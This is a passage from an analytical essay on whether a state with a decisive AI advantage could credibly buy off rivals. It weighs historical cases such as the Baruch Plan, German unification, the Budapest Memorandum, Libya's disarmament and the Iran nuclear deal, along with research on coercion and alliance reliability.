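The political scientist John Ikenberry offers a more hopeful account in *After Victory* (2001). He argues that leading states can gain by restraining themselves after winning major wars. The winner accepts limits on its power, and weaker states accept rules that will still benefit the winner later. They agree because the rules make it less likely that the winner will dominate or abandon them.

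Ikenberry finds such arrangements most likely when the winner's lead is very large and the states involved are democracies. If the United States made an AI breakthrough, it would have such a lead, but a deal with China would involve a state that is not a democracy.

Ikenberry's argument also depends on the winner expecting to decline. The winner starts out "sitting on a declining power base" (quoted in Jervis, Nau and Schweller, *Institutionalized Disagreement*, 2002) and wants rules that will outlast its lead. The American debate over the bomb fits this fairly well. Bush and Conant, who thought other countries could soon catch up, favoured sharing scientific information, while Groves expected a long monopoly and opposed giving up the bomb. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would expect to keep it, so it would lack the main motive for restraint that Ikenberry describes.

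Roland (2003), reviewing the book, notes another restriction, that Ikenberry concentrates on "non-predator" states. A rival facing an AI leader cannot start by assuming that the leader is one.

Randall Schweller doubts that institutions restrain strong states. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of the book, Schweller (2001) praises Ikenberry's account as a first step but is not convinced that organisations such as NATO limit American power. In the 2002 exchange he argues that an institution is either a tool of strong states, and so binds only weak ones, or independent of strong states, and so cannot bind them. He notes that the United States rushed to enlarge NATO after the Cold War, which a restrained power would be unlikely to do. He thinks America's allies accepted its strength because they trusted its intentions.

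Robert Jervis concedes that no institution will stop a great power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. He thinks institutions matter before that point, by changing what governments want and what tools they have. For example, NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status, which helps to explain why Germany never built nuclear weapons. Even Soviet leaders were influenced to some degree. In 1981 Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, argued against sending troops into Poland because doing so would undo years of work for peace.

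If Jervis is right, long cooperation could make a leader's promises more reliable, but this takes years and can go backwards. Ikenberry returned to his argument in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), considering the Iraq War and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order.

### How the two offers compare

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | German unification, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
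| Who was ahead | The United States, with the only atomic bombs | West Germany, with money and American support |
| What the Soviet Union could still do | Invade Western Europe or build its own bomb | Keep its troops in East Germany and withhold its legal consent |
| What it would receive early | Little beyond information needed to set up the system | Food, credits and payments |
| What it would give up early | Secrecy about its uranium | Agreement in principle, then its legal rights |
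| What came last | The end of the American bomb stockpile | The departure of Soviet troops |
| Result | Refusal, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 | Acceptance, and withdrawal by August 1994 |

The side that moved last kept its leverage longest. In 1946 that would have been the United States, and in Germany it was the Soviet Union, at least in withdrawing its troops. This favours a buy-off in which the leader delivers first and the rival disarms slowly, if at all.

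But the two offers differed in more than their order. Baruch asked Stalin to give up a weapon that he thought he needed and could soon have. Kohl asked Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West, to give up an expensive position in a country he was already losing. Stalin might have refused even if he had been offered cash up front.

An AI breakthrough would differ from both cases. A country that is behind in nuclear weapons can stop building once its arsenal would survive an attack, because more bombs then add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further AI stops being useful. A rival therefore could not count on catching up as the Soviet Union did in 1949, and would have more reason to act early or demand a share of power.

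The benefits of AI would also be easier to value than those of atomic energy were in 1946, when nobody knew what it was worth to an economy. Businesses around the world already use AI, so a leader could offer its rival something more tempting than radioactive tracers and a promise of electricity. But inspectors would have a harder job than those Baruch proposed, because private companies develop most AI and software is harder to control than uranium.

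Unification changed who governed East Germany, but it left the Soviet Union with its own government and nuclear arsenal. West Germany was not trying to dominate the world, and it had to consider its allies and treaties. A government facing an AI leader would be giving up much more than the Soviet Union did by consenting to unification.

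## What became of security guarantees once the weaker side had given up its leverage

In 1946 and 1990 the Soviet Union had a large army and could defend itself whatever it signed. A rival that takes a leader's money may end up weaker than the Soviet Union was, so it can learn more from states that gave up a source of strength and then had to rely on a promise.

### Fear of the next demand

Strong states often fail to get their way by threatening weak ones. In *Coercion, Survival and War*, Haun examined 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003. The United States tried coercion in 23 of them and failed about half the time. In some cases it had demanded so much that giving in would have endangered the weaker state's survival.

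Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, offers an explanation that also covers smaller demands. A state that gives in gets a reputation for giving in, so it has to expect more demands later. In his model, the strong state can compensate the target for this by asking for less or adding a side payment, and even a target that worries about its reputation will then accept. But Sechser argues that military strength makes it harder for the strong state to judge how much compensation the target needs, so it tends to offer too little.

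In the worked example, the rival would accept any payment above 15. Suppose accepting also exposes it to later demands that would leave it 25 worse off. It would then accept only a payment above 40. A leader that offered 30 would think it was being generous, but the rival would punish it and the leader would finish at -20.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion needs a believable assurance of restraint as well as a believable threat. A decisive advantage makes the leader's threats more believable but its assurances less so.

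### How often allies keep their pledges in war

Political scientists have tried to count how often states keep their promises to allies. Early research suggested that allies join a state at war only about 25 per cent of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) put the figure at 74.5 per cent.

The difference comes from what counts as a broken promise. Many alliance treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and many do not require anyone to fight. A state that promised only neutrality keeps its word by staying out of the war, but the older method counted it as unreliable. Leeds and colleagues instead compared each state's actions with what its treaty required.

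*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) updated the data and extended them to cover 1816 to 2003. It found that states honoured only 50 per cent of their commitments overall, with a rate of 66 per cent before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards. Leeds and colleagues had stopped at 1944. About a third of the gap between the two studies comes from changes to the older cases, and the rest comes from adding newer wars.

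States also kept some kinds of promise more often than others. They honoured more than 70 per cent of neutrality agreements and of pacts to attack together, but only 41 per cent of defence pacts and 37 per cent of non-aggression pacts. A leader's promise not to overthrow a rival's government is most like a non-aggression pact.

However, these studies cover only promises tested by war. Suppose 100 states have a protector. Would-be attackers believe 80 of the protectors and leave those states alone. They attack the other 20, and half of those protectors fight. A study of wars would find that protectors keep their word 50 per cent of the time, although 90 of the 100 states got the promised protection. By such counts, the United States has honoured none of its alliance commitments since 1945, yet most of its alliances have lasted.

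There is some evidence that alliances prevent attacks. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a study by Leeds and others of disputes from 1816 to 2000. States whose alliances required close military coordination in peacetime were 23 per cent less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute than those whose alliances required little.

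A defence pact can work by deterring a third state, but a rival that makes a deal with a leader is relying on the state that might attack it, and the leader knows better than anyone whether it means to keep its promise. The rival can't take much comfort from dealing with a democracy either. According to *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, an alliance's reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to back out. A leader with a decisive advantage would have many such opportunities.

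### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 strategic bombers in Ukraine. *The Budapest Memorandum* (Cruise, 2026) calls this the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world.

Ukraine had nuclear weapons on its territory but could not simply use them, because Moscow kept the launch codes. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped negotiate the deal, told Averre in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin* that most of the infrastructure for maintaining the weapons was in Russia and would have cost Ukraine a huge amount to replace. Ukraine had also said in 1990 that it intended to become a non-nuclear state. It could still delay handing over the warheads, and in return for them it got American aid and Russian fuel for its nuclear power stations.

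It also got the Budapest Memorandum, which Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed on 5 December 1994. The text is short, and the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession* (1994) reproduces it in full. The three nuclear powers made five commitments, and all four signatories made the sixth:

1. They would respect "the independence and sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine".
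2. They would refrain from "the threat or use of force" against its territory or political independence, and would never use their weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the United Nations Charter.
3. They would not use economic coercion to make Ukraine serve their own interests.
4. They would seek immediate help from the Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression, or a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used".
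5. They would not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear state.
6. They "will consult" if a question arises about these commitments.

In the first five paragraphs of the Budapest Memorandum, the nuclear powers only "reaffirm" commitments, and none of them promised to fight for Ukraine. The fourth paragraph does not cover a conventional invasion, and even in a nuclear war Russia could have vetoed any help from the Security Council. The English title uses the word "assurances", which American officials preferred because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. The Russian and Ukrainian titles use the word for guarantees, and all three texts are equally valid.

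Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, breaking the first two commitments. Cruise recounts that Russia refused to attend when Ukraine called for the consultations. President Vladimir Putin argued that the revolution in Kyiv might have created a new state, and that Russia had signed nothing with that state. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations in October 2014, almost twenty years after signing it. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and in December 2026 it was still firing missiles at Kyiv.

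Russia plainly broke the promise it made to Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum. Britain and the United States did not attack Ukraine, and they had never promised to defend it. Polskie Radio (2025), the Polish public broadcaster, complains that they did too little to stop Russia, but the memorandum required little of them. Ukraine's foreign ministry now says that political assurances do not work without effective enforcement, according to UNN's *Why the Budapest Memorandum became a bitter lesson in Ukraine's history*.

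A defence pact with Western troops on Ukrainian soil would probably have had a better chance of deterring Russia, but nobody was offering one in 1994. Keeping the warheads might also have worked, if Ukraine could have paid for them and gained control of them. Pifer doubts that NATO, the European Union or most countries would have had warm relations with Ukraine if it had kept them. Ukraine was therefore choosing between a weak promise and an expensive arsenal that it could not yet fire, which makes its decision to accept the promise easier to understand.

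Ukraine faces a similar choice in the current peace talks. In December 2025 American negotiators offered it guarantees like NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. According to the Khaleej Times commentary *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026), President Trump said in November 2026 that he wanted a deal before he talked about guarantees. Russia was demanding the rest of the Donbas region and a limit on the size of Ukraine's army. Ukraine would therefore have to give up land before it knew what would protect the rest of the country.

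### Libya

In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and his longer-range missiles. He had no nuclear bomb, and much of his equipment for enriching uranium was still in boxes.

Libya moved quickly to carry out its side of the deal. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. More followed by ship. Libya also began to destroy its chemical weapons but had not finished by 2011.

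The West also kept its side of the deal. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Gaddafi still thought he had received too little. In November 2009 his government held up the last shipment of highly enriched uranium while complaining about its rewards. It released the uranium a month later, which left Libya with none to withhold.

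In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Gaddafi, and he sent his forces against them. In March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO's bombing helped the rebels win. They captured and killed him in October.

Britain and the United States gave Gaddafi what they had offered in 2003, and neither had publicly promised to keep him in power, so it is hard to say that they broke the bargain. That promise was the guarantee he needed most, but it would have been difficult to write. If it had covered a government that was shooting its own citizens, Western voters might have demanded that their leaders break it, and if it had made an exception for such cases, it would not have saved him. The assurances for individual party leaders on Justen's list of possible offers would have the same problem.

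An escrow arrangement might have given Gaddafi some protection, but the United States, the stronger side, had deposited nothing that he could seize. It was instead holding Libyan government assets, and in 2011 it froze about $30 billion of them.

It is unclear what Gaddafi lost by disarming. A half-built enrichment programme would not have stopped NATO's aircraft, and Libya might not have managed to build a bomb by 2011. A finished bomb might well have made the intervention too dangerous, and other governments focused on that possibility.

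North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya, and had then attacked it. The attack gave North Korea a good argument for refusing later offers, though the country had already tested two nuclear bombs by then and did not need Libya's example to persuade it to build them. The Khaleej Times commentary says that Iranian hardliners who want their country to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty also cite Libya as evidence.

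### Iran

Iran gave up less than Ukraine or Libya did. In 2015 it made a deal with the United States, China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the European Union. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the about 90 per cent needed for a bomb, and to ship most of its stockpile abroad in return for relief from sanctions. It kept some of its centrifuges and all of its expertise, so it could start again if the other side reimposed sanctions.

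In 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. About a year later, Iran began to exceed those limits step by step. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

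#### The automatic return of sanctions

The deal contained the automatic penalty described earlier, known as snapback. Once it was triggered, sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran from the return of sanctions.

France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback in August 2025, a few weeks before the provision would have expired, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. In the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, Russia and China say that snapback never took effect, because the United States had left the deal and the Europeans had violated it too. They have blocked the appointment of a chair for the sanctions committee.

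The sanctions had returned automatically, but Russia and China, two of the most important governments, would not enforce them. In September 2026 they also vetoed a resolution to let a panel of experts continue monitoring the sanctions. The vote was 11 to 2 (The Times of Israel, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). By October the United States was seeking a new monitoring body (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

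The larger fault was that snapback worked only against Iran. If Iran broke the deal, it faced worldwide sanctions, but if the United States broke it, Iran could only resume enrichment, which helped make it a target. The deal therefore gave the weaker side a way to respond if the stronger side withheld the promised benefits, but no protection against how the stronger side might react.

#### Two wars and another agreement

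Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined the attack by bombing nuclear sites. Both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports. Pakistan arranged a ceasefire in April, and on 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to guide talks on a final settlement.

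AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes draft terms under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them. A president can withdraw a waiver in a day, but Iran would need working centrifuges and much more time to enrich the uranium again, so it would bear most of the risk.

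The agreement soon broke down. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed after 15 days, and each side accuses the other of violating the truce. In Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, he asks what the point of an agreement would be if somebody violated it two months later. The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its stockpile of enriched uranium and never enrich again, while Iran wants assurances that nobody will attack it again and refuses to send the uranium abroad.

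Inspectors cannot settle the matter because Iran will not let them into the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended. On 4 December 2026, Pakistan was still offering to mediate talks that had stalled over security guarantees and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Shafaq News' *Pakistan renews commitment to mediation between US, Iran* (2026).

The United States broke its promise of sanctions relief, but the 2015 nuclear deal did not include a promise not to attack Iran. A treaty approved by the Senate might have lasted longer, though presidents have left treaties too, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A large American deposit in a neutral country would have made leaving the deal more expensive. Congress was very unlikely to agree to that in 2015, when many members thought Iran was already getting too much.

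### Promises that held

Ukraine, Libya and Iran are well-known cases because things went badly for them, so judging by them alone makes security guarantees look worse than they are. Kazakhstan gets much less attention. Like Ukraine, it inherited more than a thousand Soviet warheads, gave them up, and received a nearly identical memorandum from the same three powers on the same day. None of those powers has attacked it.

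The memorandums for Ukraine and Kazakhstan had practically the same wording, so the wording cannot explain why Russia invaded Ukraine and not Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan joined a Russian-led military alliance and never tried to join NATO, so Russia had less reason to attack it. Its memorandum may have held only because no one had much desire to break it. Belarus also received a memorandum, but it has become such a close ally of Russia that we can learn little about Russian restraint from its case.

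Cuba is a harder test, because the United States clearly wanted to get rid of Fidel Castro's government and had backed a failed invasion in 1961. In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its nuclear missiles from the island, and President Kennedy promised not to invade. He also secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey, and did so within six months. The United States did not invade Cuba during the rest of the Cold War, but it kept plotting to kill Castro for some years.

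This promise was more poorly designed than the Budapest Memorandum. There was no treaty, and Kennedy had made his pledge depend on inspections that Castro then refused. The promise probably held because the Soviet Union had removed only its missiles in Cuba. The Soviets still had other nuclear weapons and could have put pressure on West Berlin, so breaking the promise would have been a serious risk for an American president.

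NATO's expansion after 1990 showed that having an arsenal does not ensure that other countries keep every promise they make to you. The American promise not to invade Cuba concerned a Soviet ally, and Soviet retaliation for breaking it was much more credible than retaliation for expanding NATO.

### Giving up a weapon and giving up a chance to punish

Ukraine gave up warheads, and Libya gave up a weapons programme. A rival that accepts a buy-off gives up a chance to punish the leader, but it may not have to give up any missiles. If the leader cheats soon afterwards, the rival can still retaliate. Its position is therefore better than Ukraine's after 1996 and closer to the Soviet Union's after the Cuban crisis.

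However, the rival's position could get worse without anyone breaking a promise, as the leader's missile defences improved. Unlike Ukraine, which knew when its last warhead had left, the rival might not know when it had lost the ability to retaliate, and the leader would have good reason not to tell it.

The leader has a problem too, because a rival that agrees not to punish it could later change its mind. Libya's centrifuge parts were shipped to Tennessee, but a rival can't hand over its restraint in the same way, so the leader would prefer to share the benefits in stages. This is close to what the United States did with Iran, which agreed to limit its nuclear programme but kept the ability to resume it, and received only about two years of sanctions relief before the Americans withdrew from the deal.

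A rival could reduce this danger by insisting on full payment before its arsenal becomes useless. If the rival expected the leader to need three years to build defences, and its price was 15, it could ask for 7.5 a year for two years. It would still need the leader to leave its government alone from the fourth year on.
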